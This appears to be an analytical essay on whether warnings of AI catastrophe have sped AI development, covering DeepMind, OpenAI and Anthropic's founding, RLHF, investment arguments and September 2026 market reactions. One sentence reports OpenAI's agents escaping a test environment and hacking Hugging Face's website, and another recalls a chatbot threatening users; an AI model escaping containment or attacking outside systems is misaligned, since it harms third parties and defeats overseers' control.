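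He also took an example from AI. In 2006, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that assuming artificial intelligence is impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Bostrom concluded that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years. Nordmann accused him of moving from "we cannot rule it out" to "it is as likely as not", and compared this to the way creationists shift the burden of proof.

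That is a little unfair, because Bostrom asked his readers only to consider the possibility. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, and if the possible loss is large enough, some preparation makes sense even at low odds. Nordmann's objection applies to speakers who forget the "if", but not to those who keep a probability attached to it.

Some of his examples have also held up better than others. He mocked a workshop report that calculated that brain implants might match the speed of natural speech by 2020. The report based this on a rise from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits a minute, or about five letters. Implants did not match natural speech by 2020, but in 2023 teams at Stanford and at the University of California, San Francisco, reported implants that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, nearly half the speed of conversation.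 Human-level AI by the middle of the century looks far less fanciful now than it did in 2007.

Nordmann's better advice was to ask why we should accept a forecast now, instead of asking what the future will bring. The behavior of present AI systems can be a reason to accept a forecast of catastrophe, and a forecast based on that behavior is closer to his climate example than to his immortality example.

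### Low expectations also keep projects going

Early work in the sociology of expectations concentrated on optimism. *Promising pessimism* (Tutton 2011) examines what three biotechnology firms filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, including deCODE, whose shares so many Icelanders had bought. The commission lets firms publish hopeful forecasts as long as they also explain what could go wrong. A firm might therefore describe a new class of drugs and then warn that it may never sell any. If the drugs fail, the warning protects the firm against investors who say it misled them, so the pessimism in the filings makes it safer for the firm to keep making promises.

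A team at a British children's hospital used pessimism for a different purpose. *Sociology of Low Expectations* (Gardner, Samuel and Williams, 2015) draws on a year of observation and interviews with the team, which offered deep brain stimulation to young people with dystonia, a disorder that causes involuntary and often painful muscle contractions. Many families arrived having watched online videos of dramatic recoveries. Before any surgery, the staff agreed on modest goals with each family.

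One patient, a sixteen-year-old called Carl in the paper, wanted to travel by bus, walk through town with his friends, write neatly and shave himself. The physiotherapist told him that buses would probably always be hard, because weak muscles rather than dystonia made him unsteady. He would still need his computer for writing. Shaving might get easier, and he could expect fewer jerky movements and perhaps fewer falls. Gardner and colleagues call this "recalibration". It allowed the team to obtain informed consent, and it protected the new treatment's reputation, which disappointed families might have damaged. The staff refused to operate on one girl because her father wanted a miracle.

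The study covers one team, and most of the detail comes from one meeting. It doesn't compare the team with a clinic that let families keep their high hopes, so the claim that lowering those hopes helped the treatment is an inference. The staff also admitted that most parents privately kept hoping for more. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt that only optimism drives innovation.

It doesn't follow that fear of catastrophe drives innovation too. Carl's physiotherapist and deCODE's lawyers were warning that a technology might do less than people hoped, while someone who says that AI could kill everyone is warning that it might do far more than people can handle. The research also creates a problem for the wider theory. If hope, doubt and terror can all help a technology advance, an investigator learns very little from finding any of them, and the useful cases are those where talk harmed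 a project.

### What happens when researchers apply this to AI

*Ask Me Anything!*, a 2024 preprint by Bareis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, applies the idea in detail to chatbots. Bareis examined company websites, public statements by 19 prominent figures in and around the technology industry, and *New York Times* coverage between November 2022 and August 2024. He read them closely for metaphors and recurring stories but did not try to count these.

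Bareis found four elements in the hype. Companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge, and OpenAI invited visitors to its page to ask ChatGPT anything. Journalists dwelt on chatbots' creepy behaviour, especially after Microsoft's chatbot urged a reporter to leave his wife. The press also described competition between giant companies as a battle, a metaphor that came more from the newspaper than from the executives. Famous people spoke of chatbots as a step towards salvation or apocalypse, and some did both at once. Elon Musk, for example, wrote within days of ChatGPT's release that it was "scary good" and that dangerously strong AI was not far off.

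Bareis considers the two open letters of 2023 the peak of the frenzy. One, from the Future of Life Institute, asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for six months, but none of the companies did. The other, from the Center for AI Safety, compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bareis argues that the letters drew attention away from misinformation and from the concentration of computing power in a few companies.

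The paper defines hype as the staging of a "laudable" but opportunistically exaggerated future, which fits salvation better than extinction. It also uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit to describe people who spread hype as indifferent to the truth of what they say. That may be right about some executives, but the list of 19 includes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and the paper has no evidence that he doesn't mean what he says. The paper also has no data on investment, as Bareis acknowledges, so it cannot show that the frightening statements raised any money.

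Bareis recommends ignoring the people who spread hype, because even criticism gives them attention. This advice follows from the theory, but anyone who took it would also ignore warnings that are true.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) later reviewed scholarship on AI and existential risk, meaning risk to the survival or long-term future of humanity. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic publications, and found 233 items. They removed duplicates, irrelevant papers and 29 more that failed their criteria on a full reading, which left 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each one.

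Bareis and colleagues found that many of the papers define AI by comparing it with human beings, often through games and benchmarks, and that a considerable share refer to consciousness or sentience. One predicts that AI will acquire motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. Numerical predictions are also common. One author argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and another gives a 5 percent chance of artificial general intelligence within a few years. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make the people who give them look like experts and, like Nordmann's "then", imply that somebody must act.

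They were most struck that almost none of the papers discuss the chips, money, politics or ownership on which AI depends. A rare exception was the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that slower growth in hardware and falling research productivity made runaway progress unlikely. AI has since advanced very quickly despite any such bottlenecks. The review concludes that the scenarios are mostly "wishful worries", the historian David Brock's phrase for problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones.

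The paper's criticism of the literature is often fair, but its conclusion goes further than its evidence. It reports its findings as "many" or "a considerable proportion", so a reader can't tell how common each fault is. The databases also leave out most of the blogs, books and preprints where much of the argument about AI safety takes place. And the main arguments for catastrophe depend on machines being capable and misaligned, which they could be without being conscious. Eighty-one weak papers would show that academics had argued badly, but not that the danger is small or that anyone acted on what they wrote.

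O'Sullivan makes the boldest version of this argument in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He calls the prophecy of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, a strategy for power, and argues that it fulfils itself. In his account, investors fund large language models because they expect superintelligence, and researchers go where the funding is. Other approaches to AI are left with too few resources, which narrows the possible futures toward the one predicted.

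But O'Sullivan describes forecasts helping to bring about powerful AI, which would have to come before any catastrophe. He treats the catastrophe as hypothetical, and as a distraction from the algorithmic surveillance of workers today. These positions are hard to reconcile. If talk of superintelligence does help to build it, its dangers deserve more attention than he gives them. If superintelligence is a fantasy, the talk may waste a great deal of money but can't bring about the disaster.

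### Nanobots and anthrax

None of these studies can show whether a warning made the feared outcome more likely. Two older cases come closer to showing this, but they suggest opposite answers.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed molecular assemblers, tiny machines that would build things atom by atom and could copy themselves. He thought they might cure diseases and make goods extremely cheap. He also warned that copies running out of control could consume the living world, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". The computer scientist Bill Joy discussed this danger in a widely read *Wired* article in April 2000 and urged scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research. If frightening forecasts always attracted funding to the technology they describe, these warnings should have brought money to assemblers.

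Nanotechnology did receive plenty of money. President Clinton had announced a national programme that January, and in 2003 Congress authorised about $3.7 billion for it over four years. Very little of this went to Drexler's machines. The Nobel prizewinning chemist Richard Smalley, one of the programme's most influential supporters, argued in 2001 that assemblers could not work, and two years later he publicly accused Drexler of frightening children. An earlier version of the 2003 bill had included a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The final law replaced it with a study of molecular self-assembly, a much less speculative subject that chemists already worked on.

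Smalley also had scientific objections, and some funders might have avoided assemblers even if nobody had mentioned grey goo. But supporters of the programme had good reason to fear a public backlash. *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) describes a 2003 warning from a University of Toronto group that nanomaterials would face a moratorium unless research on their ethics caught up with the science. The frightening forecast of grey goo made Drexler's programme a liability to everyone else in the field, and they dropped it.

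The other case began with officials who wanted to prevent an attack. In November 1997 the American defense secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. There were many similar warnings in those years. After the Taliban fled Kabul in 2001, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter bought a computer al-Qaeda had used that contained an April 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group. He wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only when its enemies drew attention to them by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make.

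A member of the audience recorded in private that the warnings had given his group the idea, which is direct evidence of a kind that critics of catastrophe claims rarely have. The group then started a small weapons programme, recruited a microbiologist and set up a laboratory in Afghanistan, but it never produced a usable biological weapon. The warnings therefore appear to have led to a weapons programme and some increase in the danger, but not to the mass deaths they described.

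How much they added is uncertain. A Japanese cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway made news worldwide, and al-Qaeda had reportedly tried to buy uranium even earlier. Its leaders might well have become interested in such weapons without Cohen's help.

The cases differ mainly in whether someone who heard the warning wanted the power it described and thought they could get it. Nanotechnology's funders wanted better materials and smaller electronics. They could have those without assemblers, which nobody knew how to build, so they lost almost nothing by disowning the frightening part. Al-Qaeda wanted to cause the harm, and it had heard from the officials that the means were cheap and simple.

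Catastrophe claims about AI fall somewhere between the two. Few people want the catastrophe, but many companies and governments want the abilities that would make one possible. They cannot drop the frightening part as easily as Smalley did, because the general competence that makes an AI system dangerous also makes it valuable.

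## Did early warnings about AI help to create the companies and methods that now advance it?

On 3 February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI [artificial general intelligence] than anyone else" (quoted in Smoking Robot, *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted*, 2023). Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, has warned since the early 2000s that machines much more capable than people could kill everyone. Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped the British company DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone respectable discussed the subject, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

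Altman may not have meant this entirely seriously. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), an unsigned article, points out that he also suggested a Nobel Peace Prize for Yudkowsky, who was accusing companies like OpenAI of endangering humanity. In the same article, Yudkowsky recalls crying alone late at night after OpenAI was created. In 2021 he had written that nothing else Elon Musk did could make up for launching it, because the launch had replaced an early spirit of cooperation with a contest over who would own the technology. So he agrees that OpenAI made matters worse, but he blames its founders.

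They could both be right. Al-Qaeda's leaders took an idea from American officials' warnings but ignored the purpose of the warnings, and AI founders may have done something similar. Finding out requires asking the four questions that apply to any catastrophe claim: whether people acted because they believed it, whether their actions sped up AI, whether the extra speed added to the danger, and whether the speedup would have happened anyway.

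### DeepMind's first investor

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general intelligence. Legg was already worried about the consequences, and in a 2011 interview he called AI his number one risk for the century. At the time, Yudkowsky hosted the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, with funding from Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. According to LittleSis, a database of ties between powerful people, Hassabis met Thiel there and gained his backing.

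Hassabis had spent a year preparing for his meeting with Thiel. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, according to a New York Times report cited by Business Insider. Thiel agreed to see all three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, DeepMind's first significant investment.

The introduction came through Yudkowsky's conference, but it's less clear that his warnings had much to do with the investment. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects AI to extend human life enormously, had helped start the Summit. Yudkowsky's institute had begun in 2000 with the aim of building advanced AI sooner, before he turned to its dangers. Attendees would have heard from both hopeful and fearful speakers that AI was going to be extremely powerful. Nobody has produced evidence that Thiel invested because he was afraid.

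Two later investors fit Altman's account better. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky, and his fund came to own about 1 percent of DeepMind. Musk said in 2014 that he had invested to monitor the technology, not to make a return.

Thiel's investment was tiny by later standards. Andrej Karpathy, then at Tesla, put DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses at around $250 million, excluding computing. At that rate, $2.25 million would have lasted a little over three days. But a young company can fail because it lacks a few million dollars, and Hassabis had no product to sell. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported $650 million, and by then large companies were competing for anyone who understood neural networks. The introduction therefore mattered most between 2010 and 2012, when such people had few other sources of money.

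### OpenAI and the fear of Google

The written evidence is much better for OpenAI. In a 2015 blog post quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. On 25 May that year, he told Musk by email that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran.

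These emails became public because Musk later sued Altman and OpenAI. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports the version Musk gave in court in April 2026. He said that Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life, and that OpenAI existed because of that insult. This testimony deserves some suspicion, since Musk was seeking more than $150 billion in damages and OpenAI's lawyers said he was bitter about losing a power struggle. The emails are better evidence, because Altman and Musk wrote them before they had grounds to sue each other.

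Altman's first email expresses the fear that AI may escape human control and the fear that Google will control it. The first is a reason not to build AI, while the second is a reason to build it first, but only for someone who assumes that nobody can stop it from being built. Altman moved from the first fear to the second by making that assumption, and he doesn't seem to have spent long testing it. Although he wanted AI to be regulated, in June he suggested holding back a letter about regulation until the new laboratory was under way.

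Fear of Google also led Musk to push for a larger funding announcement for OpenAI. In November 2015, he thought the $100 million his colleagues had in mind would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, so he told them to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not give. He eventually gave at least $38 million, according to Roytburg. In February 2016, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI should pay whatever it took to hire the best people.

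OpenAI's founders could hire some researchers for much less than their market price. They first offered $175,000 a year plus stock, then added $100,000 the day after the launch because they expected DeepMind to make large counteroffers. One founding researcher had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. Altman told Musk that the recruits were saying DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. This is fairly direct evidence that the mission attracted talent that money alone might not have. But the mission also included sharing research openly and spreading the benefits of AI, which appealed to people who did not fear extinction.

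In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name does not appear in the court papers, warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to give AI away might make the world less safe. Musk agreed when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading researcher, replied to colleagues that sharing everything helped with recruitment for now, but that they could become less open as they got closer to building AI.

Other motives became more visible as the sums grew. In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, told Musk that they shared his worry about Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", but that Musk's demand for control could produce one too. They also asked Altman whether AGI was really his main motivation. In private notes from the same month, quoted in Fortune (2026), Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The notes suggest that by 2017 the founders would have had reasons to carry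 on even if they had stopped believing in the danger. They do not show that Brockman was lying in 2015, since a person can sincerely fear a catastrophe and also want to be rich.

The evidence that people acted on a claim about AI catastrophe when they founded OpenAI is about as good as such evidence gets. Whether OpenAI then made AI arrive sooner is a separate question, which depends mostly on what it did with language models.

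### Leaving OpenAI on safety grounds

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and in 2021 they started Anthropic. They said they wanted to put safety first. The journalist Karen Hao agrees in *Empire of AI* (2025) that safety was part of the dispute, but writes that Amodei also wanted more control over how AI developed. His group had come to distrust Altman, partly because of how he handled OpenAI's deal with Microsoft and the commercial release of GPT-3, the large language model that Amodei's teams had built.

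They also felt they had to hurry. Their own research showed that language models improved steadily as developers spent more on them, so competing would become more expensive each year they waited. These rising costs, along with their belief that AI was dangerous, gave them reason to start a company at once.

Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who gives heavily to AI safety, also invested in it. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder also donated to AI safety, later bought about $500 million of non-voting shares. Tallinn says his policy is to invest in AI companies and spend the proceeds on safety. He has conceded that critics of this policy have a fair point, but he thinks Anthropic would have raised the same money from ordinary venture capitalists, possibly on better terms. He also thinks the founders preferred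 investors who cared less about profit. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had long written about AI risk, declined to invest because he didn't want to signal approval of the company's plans.

Tallinn's argument is convincing about money, since investors would have been eager to back the people who built GPT-3. It is less convincing about recruitment, because he admits that well-known safety donors may have helped the company attract its first staff, who are harder to replace than funding.

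Anthropic also slowed AI development in some ways and sped it up in others. It trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research and didn't release it until March 2023, after ChatGPT. If it had released Claude straight away, the chatbot boom might have started about half a year earlier. But in 2023 it told investors that it planned to spend $1 billion over eighteen months on a model ten times more capable than the best then available. Regardless of why its founders left OpenAI, they had created another well-funded competitor.

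### A safety method that made chatbots usable

Early warnings also influenced what researchers worked on. The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Safety researchers had written for years that nobody can specify exactly what people want from a machine, and that a machine pursuing a badly specified goal may do harm. Paul Christiano, who developed RLHF at OpenAI with Amodei and others, wanted to solve this problem.

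The method starts with comparisons. A person looks at two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. From many such choices, a second model learns to give every answer a score, r, such that:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two scores are equal, the model predicts that people will choose each answer half the time. If A scores two points higher, it predicts they will choose A about 88 percent of the time. The developers then train the original system to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for changing too much from how it wrote before. Without the penalty, the system tends to produce odd answers that the scoring model overrates.

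In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, Amodei and Legg, used this approach to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Nobody had written a formula for a good backflip. The robot learned from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. OpenAI later applied the method to language models. The original GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so a user who asked for advice might get a list of similar questions. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, even though GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger.

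ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. Critics within the AI safety community argued that a safety technique had set off the biggest commercial boom in the field's history.

Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He had always expected simple human feedback to fail on tasks that people cannot judge well, but he thought researchers needed a working version before they could study the failures and test better methods. He also argued that human feedback mattered less to the success of chatbots than people assumed. Developers could get much of the benefit by training models to imitate good answers, and laboratories would have adopted human feedback once it was commercially valuable. His rough guess was that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

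Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought this was far too low. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment, and credited human feedback with at least half of that. He thought imitation was a poor substitute because it gave developers less control over what a chatbot would refuse to say. He pointed to Microsoft's chatbot, which had threatened and insulted users in February 2023. Microsoft seemed to have trained it without human feedback of this kind. Others in the discussion thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

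OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people rated highly, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement, while another commenter had found the older model unimpressive at conversation and ChatGPT clearly better. OpenAI may also have changed the training data between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

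Once the two men gave numbers, they disagreed less than they had seemed to. Habryka estimated that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano could accept that, and estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he expected the extra money to go to companies aiming directly at general intelligence. On his figures, human feedback accounts for at least four to eight weeks. Even Habryka, the critic, estimated a speedup of less than four months, though both men were guessing in early 2023, before companies had spent most of the money that followed ChatGPT.

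A harder objection to answer is that if other people would soon have developed the method anyway, its benefits for safety would also have arrived anyway, so Christiano can't discount the harm without discounting the good. He replied that most scientific contributions consist of doing something sooner, and that the benefit of an early start on safety outweighs the harm of speeding up progress by a few days. Whether he is right depends on what researchers did with the head start. By 2023 they had working systems to study but were still far from solving the harder problems that the method was supposed to lead to.

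### Building larger models in order to study them

Christiano himself thought a stronger case against safety researchers was that they had helped to train the language models in the first place. Hao's account supports this. Amodei oversaw safety research at OpenAI and wanted a language model good enough to discuss human values with the people training it. His researchers worked with Alec Radford, who had built the first GPT, to train larger and larger versions. GPT-2, which they finished in early 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns) and was one of the largest language models of its time.

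OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only a small version, saying that people might use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI had warned about misuse, not extinction, but newspapers reported that it had built a program too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity.

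The staged release did little to keep the technology out of other hands. In August, two recent graduates published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. In November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave other researchers nine months to study the smaller versions and gave OpenAI practice at withholding a model, which it did again with GPT-3. But the coverage also made GPT-2 famous and gave engineers at rival companies a good reason to look at how it worked.

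Amodei argued that OpenAI should make GPT-3 much larger than GPT-2 and build it as fast as possible, but not release it immediately. He thought the lead over competitors would give the company time to make its models safe. He wanted to train GPT-3 on ten thousand of Nvidia's best chips at once, when most researchers thought a few dozen was a lot. Some colleagues preferred to grow the models gradually. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2.

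This is the clearest case of people using a safety argument to justify faster development. The plan depended on keeping the lead, but OpenAI gave up much of it within months. In January 2020 Amodei and his colleagues published their findings on how performance improves with more data, computing and parameters, and in June the company began selling access to GPT-3. Researchers at Google, DeepMind and Facebook asked their managers for similar resources. Others at OpenAI also pushed for faster development, for different reasons. Sutskever believed in large models on scientific grounds, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to make the biggest bet he could.

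Donors and career advisers helped to fund and staff these projects. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded largely by Moskovitz, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 under an arrangement that put the foundation's director on OpenAI's board. The careers charity 80,000 Hours has for years recommended safety-related jobs at the leading companies. Some of the funders' staff have since moved to the companies. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for example, left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models.

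Supporters of these moves argue that if everyone who worries about catastrophe stays away, the people who worry least will build AI, and progress will slow only slightly. Critics answer that the companies gain moral standing as well as workers. In a 2018 email Brockman described the "moral high ground" as OpenAI's biggest tool, and employing respected safety researchers makes that easier to claim. Which side is right probably depends on the job. Testing models for dangerous behaviour adds little to their abilities, but making them follow instructions better adds a good deal, even if the researchers doing each have "safety" in their job titles.

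### What would have happened without the warnings?

Much of modern AI came from people who gave little thought to catastrophe. In 2012 Sutskever, Alex Krizhevsky and their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in a contest to identify objects in photographs. Its error rate was about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up, and they had trained it on two graphics chips made for video games. Several companies then bid for the three men's new firm, and Google bought it for $44 million, roughly twenty times what Thiel had put into DeepMind. Facebook opened its own AI laboratory the following year. These companies wanted better search, advertising and photo tagging, and would have wanted them even if Yudkowsky had never written about AI.

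The same is true of the main ingredients of language models. Google researchers invented the transformer, the type of network used in every GPT, in 2017 while working on translation. Radford's idea of training one to predict text had no connection with safety work either. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft all built models larger than GPT-2 before GPT-3 appeared, the biggest with 17 billion parameters. But these companies had already seen GPT-2, so we can't tell from these models what they would have done without OpenAI.

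Hao thinks OpenAI's role was decisive. Google's leaders turned down a proposal to pool the company's computing for one giant model and changed their minds only after ChatGPT came out. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for the technology without clearly explaining its use. But Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021, and two of the engineers behind its chatbot work left to found Character.AI, which opened its own chatbot to the public two months before ChatGPT. Even without OpenAI, someone would have released a capable chatbot to the public, probably within a few years.

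The warnings could plausibly have brought a product like ChatGPT forward by anywhere from zero to about three years, and one year seems a fair middle estimate. That estimate assumes that OpenAI's existence brought such a product forward by two years, and that there was an even chance that nobody would have founded a similar laboratory without the fear of an AI catastrophe. Both numbers are guesses. Someone who believes Hao's account could double the two-year figure, and someone impressed by LaMDA could cut it to six months.

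The effect on when much more powerful AI arrives is probably smaller, perhaps a few months and at most a year or two. Later models need enormous numbers of chips, and a company that starts late can catch up quickly if the chips are already available. Christiano and others at OpenAI used this as an argument for moving early. They feared that if AI research lagged behind hardware, somebody would eventually combine the two and make a sudden jump, leaving little time to adjust. Critics point out that more spending on AI also leads chipmakers to make more chips. In February 2023, Altman also made the argument about avoiding a sudden jump, but he later tried to raise huge sums for new chip factories, which would make such a jump easier.

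Even a year matters only if people would have used it to make AI safer. Most safety research needs capable systems to experiment on, so a year without them might have produced little, although governments could have used the time to prepare. Founders who feared AI may also have made their companies more careful than other owners would have. OpenAI spent more than six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, and Anthropic held back its first Claude for about a year. But Google, the company OpenAI's founders feared, had kept its chatbot LaMDA from the public, partly because it worried that LaMDA would say something false or offensive. That worry is different from a fear of losing control of AI, and it might not have held Google back for long. Still, Google hurried out a rival chatbot only after OpenAI had released ChatGPT.

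## Do warnings of catastrophe attract investment?

Some early investors in AI companies, such as Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk, put money in because they feared what AI could do. Critics who call catastrophe claims a sales pitch are thinking of investors who want profit, and who hear that AI could kill everyone and conclude that such a powerful technology must be worth owning.

Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the most valuable companies in history have to be selling the most powerful technology in history, because nothing less would justify their valuations. A technology that could wipe out civilisation sounds that powerful, and customers may infer that it can handle routine tasks such as email. Serazio thinks companies need such a pitch because AI is extremely expensive and its business model is still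 speculative.

Richard Seymour makes a harsher version of the argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), calling the warnings "criti-hype". In his view, insiders who warn of extinction are also claiming that their own work matters more than anything else and deserves a huge share of society's resources. Executives who consider themselves careful can also use the warning to justify continuing, by saying that reckless people would build the technology if they stopped.

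Neither writer thinks the people giving the warnings have to be lying. Seymour doesn't doubt that the two Anthropic researchers he discusses mean what they say, and Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. Their argument is about how investors respond, so it would not be refuted by proof that a researcher is sincere, or confirmed by proof that an executive is cynical, since a cynical pitch can fail.

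### What a warning could do to a share price

A risk that AI will kill everyone does not make AI companies less attractive relative to other investments, because an investor who bought a bakery instead would also lose everything. A 10 percent chance of extinction reduces the expected value of both the AI company and the bakery by a tenth.

Suppose investors value an AI company at $1 trillion. A warning then convinces them that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, but also that the technology is stronger than they had thought, so the company will be worth $1.3 trillion if AI doesn't kill everyone. The expected value is now 0.9 × $1.3 trillion, or $1.17 trillion, so the warning has raised the price. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that the sales-pitch argument is at least coherent.

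The same warning may also lead governments or the companies themselves to slow down. If that delays all the profits by three years, and investors discount future money at 10 percent a year, the expected value becomes 1.17/1.1³, or about $0.88 trillion. The company is now worth less than before the warning, and has lost slightly more than the bakery. So if Serazio and Seymour are right, AI shares should tend to rise relative to others when people hear only that AI is dangerous, and the effect should weaken or reverse when they hear that somebody may restrain it. (Smaller disasters are different, because a company whose product causes one may have to pay for it while the bakery does not.)

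The argument also assumes that investors learn something about AI's power from the warning. That was plausible in 2010, when Hassabis had no product to show them. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45 percent in three months (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). For investors, such figures are much better evidence of what the technology can do than a frightening post on social media.

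Companies also sell AI more directly, through advertising. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found hopeful themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, though the advertisers were addressing customers, not shareholders.

### The warnings of September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had reportedly been there for only about six weeks, or a few months at most (Tenbarge, 2026, *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*). Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He also complained that Anthropic was racing to reach superintelligence first because it believed it was the only responsible laboratory (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry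 is ‘gambling with our lives’*).

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said that Coxon was right. According to the website The State of AI, Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the decade at more than 10 percent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* (Garfinkle, 2026) suggests that this warning spread further than similar earlier ones partly because OpenAI's agents had recently escaped from a test environment and hacked the website of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

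On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced models. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported him, according to AFP's *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026). Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because of safety concerns.

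American stock markets were open for three full days between Coxon's warning and Amodei's proposal. Coxon had criticised the rush to build superintelligence, so his posts may have made some investors think about restraint, but the heads of the companies had not yet called for it. Wednesday to Friday is therefore a rough test of how investors respond to danger, and the following Monday is a test of how they respond to a possible slowdown.

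The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 0.39 percent on Wednesday, and the Nasdaq Composite, which has a larger share of technology companies, fell 0.64 percent. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.4% as Tech Leads a Broad Market Retreat* (2026) attributed the declines to the prospect of higher interest rates. The S&P 500 lost another 0.6 percent on Thursday, which ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 9/10/2026* (2026) linked to a jump in oil prices. Thursday's loss was the index's fourth in a row, so the decline had started before Coxon posted anything. On Friday oil prices fell and the index gained 0.86 percent, which left it about 0.2 percent below Tuesday's close.

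News about the hardware business explains Friday's share price movements better than a fear of extinction does. Dell rose 11.95 percent and Super Micro 7.28 percent, according to Yicai's *美股收涨* (2026), a Chinese market summary. Both build servers for AI data centres, so their gains could be cited as evidence that warnings of catastrophe attract investment. But Nvidia, which makes the chips inside many of those servers, closed almost unchanged, while HP and CDW, which sell a lot of ordinary office equipment, gained about 8 percent each.

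On Monday, by contrast, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, fell 5.86 percent in New York (정, 2026, *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향*, in Korean). Nvidia lost 3.36 percent, AMD 4.40 percent and Marvell 7.32 percent. The S&P 500 fell only 0.48 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026), partly because shares in some of the largest chip buyers rose. That morning Alphabet was up almost 2 percent, Microsoft 1.6 percent and Meta about 1.4 percent, though Amazon was down.

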